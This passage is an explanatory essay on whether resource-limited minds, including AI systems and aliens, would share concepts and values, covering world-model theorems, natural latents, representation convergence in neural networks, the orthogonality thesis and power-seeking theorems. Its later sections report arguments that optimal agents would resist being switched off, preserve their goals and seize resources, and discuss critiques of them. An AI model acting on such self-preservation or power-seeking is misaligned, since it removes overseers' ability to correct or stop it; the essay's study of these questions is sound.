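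A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose the walker cannot see the barometer and wins a prize for correctly betting whether it will rain. We announce that, with probability q, something will force the day to be dry. The walker bets on rain while q is small and switches when q reaches 1/3. The two bets must be equally good at that point, so two-thirds of the natural chance of rain is 1/2, and the natural chance is 3/4. We then repeat the experiment twice, first with the needle held at "fair" and then with it held at "storm". If the walker switches at 1/3 both times, the needle has no effect on the rain.

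If an agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the causal model inferred from them is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causes. For small shortfalls, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can make good decisions after these changes.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision can't affect the rest of the situation. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most things that animals do change their situation. The best decision has to depend on the conditions. The agent also has to cope with an enormous range of changes, and in the simplest version it knows which change has occurred. A creature that meets only a few kinds of change could get by knowing much less about causes. In this theorem, the agent must learn causes because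 it can cope with so many changes, not because it lacks time or memory.

### World models in agents that pursue goals

The sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), drops the requirement that decisions do not affect the world, and studies agents that act step by step. Here a world model is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state of the world for every current state and action.

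Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who sees which action the agent chooses for each goal can work out the table.

We could put a robot in front of a lever that sometimes opens a door, which then swings shut. We ask it to pull the lever 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. A capable robot picks the likelier goal. If we raise k and the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 70, the lever must work about 70 per cent of the time.

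For a next state whose true probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 subgoals and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have a detailed model, even if it often fails. But with P = 0.01 and 101 subgoals, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent needn't know that the event can happen at all.

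Agents that care only about the next step are exempt. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't work out useful limits on the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, because it only has to know which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the whole current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

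"Contain" has a weak sense here. Someone who can question the agent with enough goals can get the information, but the agent itself might never consult anything like a table. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that people can regard even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

The theorems leave a larger gap on the question of objects, because both start from a list of variables or states that somebody has already drawn up. A world with 50 yes-or-no features has about a quadrillion states, and a table of what each action does in each state would count as a perfect world model even though it contains no objects. Two agents could share this table and still divide the world into quite different objects.

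### A temperature that every mind can find

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities such as temperature. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

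The main example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Suppose Alice and Bob know the amount of gas but not its temperature, and consider two small regions on opposite sides of the container. Alice uses temperature to explain what she finds there. Once she knows it, she would learn almost nothing more about the right region from a complete list of the molecules in the left one, because countless collisions have scrambled all the other information. The temperature therefore screens off the two regions from each other.

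She can also recover the temperature from either region alone. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, so their average energy gives the temperature to better than one part in a hundred million. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it screens off the observations from each other and can be recovered from each one alone.

Even if Bob has never heard of temperature, his variable must also screen off the two regions from each other, or it would not explain why one helps to predict the other. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, so the two regions share that information. Given the value of Bob's variable, they share no further information, so his variable must already include the temperature. He might use the average energy per molecule, which is temperature on another scale, or something far more cumbersome, such as the full list of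 molecules on the left. Alice could compute the temperature from either.

The guarantee is only that Bob can compute Alice's variable from his. She may not be able to compute his from hers, because his may include a great deal that hers doesn't. If his is a natural latent too, each can compute the other's. The guarantee holds only when Alice's variable is a natural latent. Bob could use either the left region or the right region itself as his variable, so he is sure to be able to compute Alice's only if it can be recovered from each region alone.

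In real cases the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She nearly always gets the same answer both times unless the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch of flips has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

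Memory limits matter here because a natural latent is the smallest variable that screens the parts of a system off from one another. With unlimited memory, Bob can keep his list of molecules, but if he has to compress his information before making a prediction, he has a reason to keep only the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition about why many kinds of system might use the same concepts, but their theorems don't prove it.

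### Where there is nothing to find

Natural latents often don't exist. Suppose two towns are each wet half the time and have the same weather three days out of four. Alice can use the north town's weather as her variable, because once she knows it, there is nothing more to learn about that town. Bob can use the south town's weather for the same reason. They make the same predictions, but neither variable is a function of the other. There is no natural latent here, because it would have to be a quantity that either town's weather revealed with certainty. Since each town can be wet or dry whatever the weather in the other, such a quantity would be the same every day and couldn't explain why the towns tend to match.

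In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the observations obey an exact constraint and are otherwise independent. Two regions of a gas obey such a constraint when they show the same temperature.

The result also depends on how the reasoners divide up what they observe. If a die has an unknown bias, the first 500 rolls give a good estimate of the bias and so do the next 500, so the bias is approximately a natural latent between the two batches. It isn't one between two single rolls, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division. This seems harmless for gas in a box, but in Minsky's scene with 50 features, agreeing on a division is most of what we wanted to explain.

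They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which limited reasoners with different senses or histories may not do. Such differences can make concepts harder to communicate. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that someone who has never seen an avocado can usually learn what it is from a few examples, because they already know about fruit. An English speaker can learn the Chinese word for "horse" from one line of a dictionary. Explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes far longer, since the speaker has to describe the animal's body and behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Hu proposes using program length to measure how much explanation a concept needs. By that measure, a concept needs little explanation when both sides have had similar experiences and have already organised them in a similar way.

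### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test some of this on trained neural networks. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

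*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, which used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision network picks out the ten other pictures with the most similar representations, and a language network does the same with the captions. The score is the share of the ten on which they agree. Chance would give about 0.01. The two networks used in most of the paper's experiments scored 0.135, which means they agreed on average on between one and two neighbours out of ten. In the original study, scores rose as the language models became more capable.

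*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the other evidence was an artefact of how similarity was measured. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Networks with more layers offer more pairs to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, so these networks can score higher by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the scores, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled captions produced.

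Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One common measure, CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among items in the two networks. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or exact distances.

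In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this compares two different kinds of measure. The neighbour measure depends only on which items are close together, while CKA depends on exact amounts of similarity. So they built a global measure that ignores exact amounts. They linked all the items in each network by the shortest set of connections and counted the connections that both networks shared. Agreement on this measure also rose with ability.

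Agreement on distances was much weaker. When You and colleagues reduced the weight of a match by about three-fifths if the two networks' distances differed by a tenth, the local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. With a rule ten times stricter, both fell below 6 per cent, and their rise with ability flattened out.

### Fifteen million pictures

Two networks may pick the same neighbours for a picture because a collection of only 1,024 pictures offers few sensible choices. If the collection contains three cars, both networks will pick the other two as neighbours of the third. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with far larger collections.

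| Items to choose from | Agreement on ten nearest neighbours | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, the vision network may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Both are reasonable choices, but they don't match. Agreement between two vision networks, or between two language networks, held up much better in the same test. So each kind of network orders the fine detail consistently, but differently from the other kind.

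Agreement didn't fall when Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at one per cent of the collection as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is also about one per cent, so the earlier tests, including those on local neighbourhoods, had measured agreement on broad categories. Longer captions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, and agreement no longer rose with ability among recent models when ability was measured by reasoning tests.

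Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large networks become. Systems whose vision and language parts match better also make fewer of the simple mistakes such systems are known for.

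These results damage Minsky's argument less than they damage the Platonic hypothesis. He needed minds to share the idea of a car, but not to agree on which two cars are most alike, and the networks' broad categories do match.

### Turning a dog into an elephant

All these tests compare how networks arrange their inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, instead studied how representations affect a network's output. For each word, they found the direction of change in a network's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word, then checked whether different networks arrange these directions in the same way.

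Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models using CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are. In the late layers, they found an average score of 0.78 between models from different families, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Models trained on similar text might have similar representations just because certain words tend to occur together, but the score was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed what word statistics could predict.

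They could also transfer directions from one model to another. They fitted a rotation between the models using other words, then used it to transfer the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text to one that answers questions about pictures. When they added this difference to one half of an image showing two dogs, the second model's answers described an elephant in that half only. This worked 92 per cent of the time across many such pairs of objects.

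But the second model had learned from pictures paired with text. A harder test used image classifiers that had never seen any text. Directions from language models still pushed these classifiers towards the right category, multiplying the odds by about 20 on average. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and two-thirds of that smaller effect also went to closely related categories. People had also chosen the 1,000 categories that the classifiers learned, and vision networks trained without such labels didn't appear to match the language models on this measure at all.

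### Limits or shared data?

All these networks learned from text people wrote and pictures people took. Any agreement between them may come from this shared material, in which case it would be weak evidence about a mind from another planet.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds shared design as a third explanation. It reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that learning makes networks less alike. It attributes the remaining similarity to the models' common architecture and the statistics of language. But Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated in wide networks, so part of the untrained models' score may be an artefact. Murphy and Brostow got the opposite result with their measure of effects on output. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained output vocabulary,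 agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.57.

Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between networks rose with size up to about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and then levelled off. If scarcity made networks agree, we might expect the smallest ones to agree most. A defender of Minsky could fairly answer that very small networks are still too small to hold the shared concepts, and that even the largest are tiny compared with the world they model. But that answer makes the claim hard to test by size alone.

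Dittrich and Kinne propose a better experiment. They start from the finding that networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, although evolution and computer training are very different processes. They attribute the match to limited resources and changing conditions, which make shortcuts wasteful for both brains and networks because the list of exceptions keeps growing.

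To separate this from shared data, researchers would keep the pictures and the network's design fixed and vary only the range of changes the network encounters in training, such as shifts in lighting or position. If shared data and tasks fully explain why networks match the brain, a network's ordinary accuracy should account for how well it matches. If Dittrich and Kinne are right, networks trained on the changes an animal encounters should match the brain better than their accuracy predicts. Dittrich and Kinne also expect some differences to remain, because a brain, which uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy, has to signal sparingly and a computer doesn't.

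*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two systems represent the same thing. Two networks might share an internal state that responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights. That state could represent horses, in which case its response to cows is an error, or it could represent "horse or cow in the dark". Even a perfect match between the networks wouldn't show which.

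### Alien where it matters

Some researchers expect AI systems to share few of the concepts that people care about most. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth (2024) interprets Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as expecting AI systems to use concepts fundamentally unlike human ones, at least in the places that matter. Yudkowsky has described the thoughts of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, people could give a powerful system an instruction that can't be translated faithfully into its concepts. Wentworth disagrees with this view, but gives it a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

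In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky himself makes a finer distinction. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are useful to any mind predicting nature. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. "Easy to understand" is an example. A mind without anything like human effort might have no such category, or might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He puts human values in this last group too.

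The theorem on natural latents fits part of this picture. Any observer can recover the temperature of a gas from any region of it. But how easy something is to understand depends on who is trying, so a mind would never discover that ease by studying only the gas.

But people are part of the world too, and they act on what they find easy, painful or worth having. Another commenter argues that a system that needed to predict human behaviour would therefore probably represent human values fairly explicitly, since predicting people by treating them as pursuing goals takes little computation. The commenter sees little reason to expect the system's own values to resemble human ones.

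## The view that useful tools are fixed and values are free

A mind can know what people want without wanting it too, as a skilled swindler does. On one view, all resource-limited minds can understand each other in this way, because the same limits push them towards the same tools but leave their values free. Much of Minsky's own paper fits this view.

### What Minsky's aliens need

Minsky lists seven things that let people solve new and hard problems quickly: subgoals, descriptions built from parts, symbols for causes, memories of similar problems, ways to allocate scarce resources, planning, and enough self-awareness to provide for one's own welfare. He expects intelligent aliens to have them too.

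Nearly everything on the list is a means. Planning and memory help a planner get whatever it is after, so the list implies that aliens have goals but not which ones. A species devoted to music and one devoted to conquest could both have all seven. Even care for one's own welfare, which sounds like a value, could be just a means, because a problem-solver that lets itself starve won't finish its work, whatever the work is.

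Minsky also thinks we will be able to talk with aliens "provided they are motivated to cooperate", but neither economics nor sparseness supplies that motive. When his imaginary critic asks about aliens who have evolved far beyond us, he concedes that we may be "unable to sympathize with what they come to regard as important". He still hopes to share their methods of accounting for time and space. These might serve as a universal currency, which both sides could use without sharing values.

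*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts a darker example that Minsky gave elsewhere. A machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might rationally turn the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computing hardware. Such a machine would agree with us completely about arithmetic but would not share our values.

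### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom calls the independence of intelligence and final goals the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures them as perpendicular axes of a graph. An artificial mind could be brilliant and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom wouldn't be surprised if aliens that evolved cared about food, injury and their offspring, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of these.

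Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be excellent at planning, and could use that skill to schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays. Showing that a goal is unreasonable therefore doesn't refute the thesis.

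Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that for any feasible goal, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong version adds that this agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that any difficulty in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

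The argument for the strong version starts with a hypothetical offer in which aliens credibly promise us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produced more. We would also keep ourselves fed, and study metallurgy if it helped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions, so it should be able to do at least as well. No agent could achieve some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, whether or not it was paid.

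Levin search is similar, since the same procedure works with any test for success. If strong orthogonality is right, the program for an agent is roughly a program for planning plus a program for the goal. Calculating pi might add very little length, while making people flourish might add a great deal. So even strong orthogonality doesn't make all goals equally likely.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes defenders of the thesis for switching between two claims. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The second is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any goal. The paperclip argument supports only the first claim.

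A few pairings of intelligence and goals are also impossible. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, says it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long if it succeeds. But such goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and most goals don't.

### Wrong sums and strange wants

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that minds could be strange is that so many minds are possible. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. This gives a claim about all of them around two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property just as many chances to be true.

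This argument proves too much, because it gives us just as much reason to expect a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody takes that to show that arithmetic is a matter of taste. Arbital replies to this objection that false beliefs about arithmetic would impair a mind in a way that strange values would not.

Suppose an agent has two trays with two paperclips on each and believes it has five paperclips. It will order a box that is too big, and the same error would hinder almost any goal that involves counting, whether the agent is counting medicines or musical instruments. Wanting only paperclips may be disastrous for everyone else, but it doesn't make an agent that adds correctly any worse at getting what it wants.

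Agents also have reasons to correct their beliefs, but these reasons don't apply to their final goals. An agent that is unsure of the colour of the sky can look up, and the answer may help with whatever it is trying to do. But no observation gives a paperclip maker a reason to stop wanting paperclips. In Arbital's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he expects that they would if he took it. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maker would refuse a pill that made it kind.

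This asymmetry is real but has limits, because a wrong belief harms an agent only if the agent's plans depend on it. In Bostrom's example, a clever bookmaker can take money from anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability, but an agent that never bets may lose little by having such beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them consistent.

But a goal may make an agent less effective even by the agent's own standards. In the discussion under the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a system with complex goals might need extra storage and communication to handle them, and constant effort to keep its internal processes from pursuing their own growth instead. He thinks human values are much more likely to create such burdens than the goal of making paperclips.

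Even so, the handicap might be small. Christiano imagines a race between two projects whose productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5 per cent less productive on average still wins about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap would matter more over many races or against many rivals. Jessica Taylor argues more broadly against strong orthogonality, but the asymmetry between tools and values can hold even if strong orthogonality isn't exactly true, as long as strange goals hinder a mind much less than bad arithmetic does. That seems right for most goals.

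### Tools for almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

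He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. All five have exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

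However, modest goals don't necessarily lead to modest behaviour. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

An example shows why such different agents would choose the same tool. A traveller must choose between two trains. One goes to a junction with onward trains to three towns, and the other goes to a fourth town with no trains out. We know nothing about the traveller's tastes, so we treat the values of the four towns as independent random draws from the same distribution. Each town is then equally likely to be the favourite. Three of the four are beyond the junction, so the junction train is the best choice three times in four.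 With 99 towns beyond the junction, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100.

None of these travellers cares about junctions, and they want to go to different places. A quarter of them should take the other train. The rest share a tool because of how the railway is laid out, and if the junction train has only one free seat, they will have to compete for it.

The example assumes that how much a traveller likes one town is independent of how much they like the others. If the three towns beyond the junction were identical seaside resorts, a traveller who disliked one would dislike them all. The three towns would then count as a single outcome, and the junction train would be best only half the time. How strongly goals converge on a tool therefore depends on which differences between outcomes the agents care about, and that depends partly on their values.

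In 1994 Don Beal and Martin Smith reported that a chess program played better the further it looked ahead, even when it gave random scores to the positions at the end of its search instead of judging how good they were. A branch with many positions is more likely to contain a very high score, so the program tended to choose moves that gave it more options later. Having many available moves is usually an advantage in chess, so the program gained a useful tool while pursuing a meaningless goal.

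### Relabelling a goal

Random draws are a poor model of where goals come from, and Turner and colleagues found a way to do without them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains it with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze avoiding ghosts. The simplified game has three possible endings: Pac-Man dies at once, survives and ends up with a cherry, or survives and ends up with an apple.

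Take a goal that gives death 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. It makes dying the best choice. But we can assign the same three numbers to the endings in six ways:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six versions favour survival. This holds for any three different numbers, so the argument doesn't need a probability distribution over goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general theorem. Suppose n different relabellings each turn every goal that leads an agent to choose A into one that leads it to choose B, and no two of the resulting goals are the same. Then, among the relabelled versions of any goal, at least n times as many lead the agent to choose B as to choose A.

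The agent only has to be retargetable, which means that changing the labels on its goal redirects its choices in this way. An agent that always walks into the ghost, whatever its goal, isn't retargetable. But many poor decision-makers are retargetable, so the theorem can apply to resource-limited reasoners as well as ideal ones.

The earlier paper by Turner and colleagues connects the argument with power, defined as how well an agent could do from a given situation, on average, over a range of possible goals. If the values of outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, a choice between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, and a choice among three has a power of 3/4.

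They then consider agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most goals, in the relabelling sense, such an agent does best to avoid any one dead end if it can reach several other permanent states. Being switched off is usually a dead end. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could, and conjecture that they would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that this doesn't prove superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover only agents that make the best possible decisions in a finite world they can see completely.

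### If simple goals are more likely

The theorems count every relabelled version of a goal equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely than others, partly because designers try to specify good goals. A simplicity prior also weights goals unequally, since each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's weight.

Return to the four towns, and call the one with no trains out the dead end. We can turn any goal that favours the dead end into one that favours another town by adding an instruction to swap the two. If the instruction takes at most c bits, the new goal has at least 1/2^c of the old one's weight. There are three towns to swap with, so the goals that favour the junction train have at least 3/2^c times the total weight of those that favour the dead end. This gives a minimum probability that the junction train is best:

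| Bits needed for a swap | Minimum probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

A simplicity prior therefore can't change much if relabelling a goal lengthens its description by only a bit or so. These figures are also worst cases, because they assume that every goal favouring the dead end is simpler than its rivals. If the simplest goals favour the other towns, the junction train's share is more than three in four.

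With longer instructions, however, the guarantee becomes almost useless, and a larger world doesn't necessarily help. If one choice leads to a dead end and another keeps a million outcomes open, counting all relabellings equally gives odds of a million to one in favour of the second. But picking out one outcome in a million takes about 20 bits, which reduces a goal's weight by a factor of about a million, so the two effects can cancel out. If the dead end is very easy to describe, as a blank screen is, simple goals might favour it about as often as all the other outcomes together. The swapping instruction may also need to include a description of the world to specify what it swaps, and that could take far more than 20 bits.

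### Detours and other limits

Having more power isn't always useful. Suppose one train goes to a junction that connects to three towns, and a direct train runs to two of them. By Turner and colleagues' measure, the junction has a power of 3/4 and the direct train 2/3. But two-thirds of travellers should take the direct train, because only those who prefer the third town need to go through the junction. Turner and colleagues use an abstract version of this case with the same numbers to show that seeking power can be a detour for most goals.

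In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list by giving agents random desires and asking which choices rationality would favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave more options open later, towards leaving less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving one's present desires. He finds no bias towards the other items on the list.

A small example shows the bias against chance. An agent can choose one of two certain outcomes, or a coin toss between two others. If the values of all four outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option 7 times in 24, slightly less than one time in three. Averaging two outcomes makes both very low and very high values rarer, and an option usually needs a high value to be the best of three. The tendency is weak, and Gallow concludes that biases like these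 give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems and argues that the theorems don't establish the danger people cite them for. An agent can prefer three options to one without wanting to take anything from anyone. To conclude that an agent that keeps its options open would disempower humanity, we need further premises about what people have that the agent could use and how much effort and risk taking it would involve.

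Christian Tarsney defends more of the original idea in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but doubts that it will help us predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a laboratory or a television station gives someone more power depends on whether they want to cure a disease or win an election. The ranking becomes clearer for an agent with a good chance of almost total control, since it could have both. So instrumental convergence may help us predict more about such agents, which would worry us most, than about agents of ordinary ability.

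The numbers in these theorems also differ from the goals of real systems. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewarding an AI system during training changes how it behaves, but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. We need experiments to find out what goals trained systems have.

### Working out what someone wants

If values are free, minds that meet will have to learn each other's values by observation. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show why this is hard in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat an agent's behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the goal and the planner from them.

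Suppose an alien watches someone lose at chess again and again. The player may want to win but plan badly, want to lose and plan well, or have no goal and just follow fixed habits. Each explanation can fit every move.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation of an agent's behaviour. For any explanation, there is another in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner does the opposite of what would achieve it. This second explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only a few bits longer. Other false explanations may be shorter than the true one, because a full account of a human planner would have to include all our biases and lapses, while saying that the agent follows certain habits and wants nothing adds very little to a description of the behaviour.

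More evidence won't settle the matter either, because the rival explanations predict the same action in every situation. This differs from predicting a sequence, where two reasoners with different simplicity priors come to agree about the next bit because wrong hypotheses eventually make wrong predictions. To choose between explanations of behaviour, the observer has to assume something the behaviour doesn't show, such as that people don't systematically work against what they want.

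This result concerns what an observer can infer about an agent's values, so it doesn't show that values are free. It would hold even if every mind wanted the same thing. But it does mean that an alien with a strong preference for simple ideas could predict the chess player's every move and still have the player's values backwards, even if the player has a definite wish to win. The player could tell the alien the truth, but speech is behaviour too, and the alien would have to work out what the player wanted to achieve by speaking.

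## The view that limits shape values too

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the chess player's wish to win and ability to plan as separate, even though an observer can't separate them. Some writers doubt that real minds divide this way. If what a mind wants depends partly on how it thinks, then limits on its thinking will affect its values as well as its mental tools.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this idea into an alternative to the orthogonality thesis. Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values but doesn't bring all minds to the same ones. She represents this view with a slanted line. She rejects both Bostrom's picture, in which intelligence and final goals are at right angles, and the opposite extreme, a diagonal line on which all minds approach the same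 final goal as they become more intelligent.

Taylor thinks something like a paperclip maker is probably possible. Taylor argues mainly against strong orthogonality, which treats an agent's planner and its goal as separate parts.

### Values that reuse a mind's machinery

A value takes fewer bits to specify if its description can reuse something the mind already contains. Suppose a planner takes 1,000 bits to describe, and two possible goals take 300 bits each on their own. One goal is to make symmetrical patterns, and 40 of its bits describe how to recognise symmetry, which the planner can already do. The planner and this goal together take 1,260 bits, while the planner and the other goal take 1,300. A simplicity prior makes the shorter combination 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely. With a planner that couldn't recognise symmetry, the two goals would be equally likely.

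Taylor argues that overlaps like this contradict strong orthogonality, because they make some pairings of mind and value more natural than others. But the advantage of those pairings may shrink as a mind learns more. A mind with a million concepts can specify any one of them in about 20 bits, so once it knows what paperclips are, wanting them needn't take more bits than wanting symmetry. If so, the pressure to reuse machinery is greatest in minds that know little.

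Limits also restrict values because small minds can't hold every goal. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that a mind smaller than its world has to compress it, and that some goals won't fit into the compressed version. For example, Taylor notes that animals that can't do mathematics won't value its beauty as mathematicians do. Strong orthogonality allows for this restriction, because the difficulty comes from the goal itself.

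*Orthogonality is expensive* adds that a system can save work by storing responses to patterns it keeps meeting, as a taxi driver learns the usual routes. But responses that suit one goal may be useless for another, so a system that could take on any goal would have to work more things out from scratch. The essay therefore treats complete independence of goals and intelligence as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with different designs at different points along it.

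The way a mind learns can also shape its values. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, Taylor discusses programs that learn to play the video game Minecraft from rewards. Rewarding a program only for beating the game fails in practice. Programs rewarded for exploring and collecting resources are much more likely to beat the game, even though they aren't learning to value beating it. For this kind of learner, some values bring more success than others. Taylor suspects the same is true of almost every kind of mind, but allows that some design might be an exception.

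### When a better theory changes what a goal means

People state their goals in terms of the things they believe exist. Suppose a caretaker wants to keep the kitchen of a large house warm, and the plan shows one kitchen. A more accurate plan shows two rooms with stoves and a pantry between them, and neither room matches the kitchen on the first plan. The caretaker must decide what to heat, and the original goal doesn't settle it.

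Taylor also compares such changes to redrawing the plan of a house. Taylor argues that intelligence affects values this way in general, because more intelligent minds adopt more accurate theories. Paperclips, for example, may be a natural category for minds near the human level but an increasingly awkward one for minds far beyond it.

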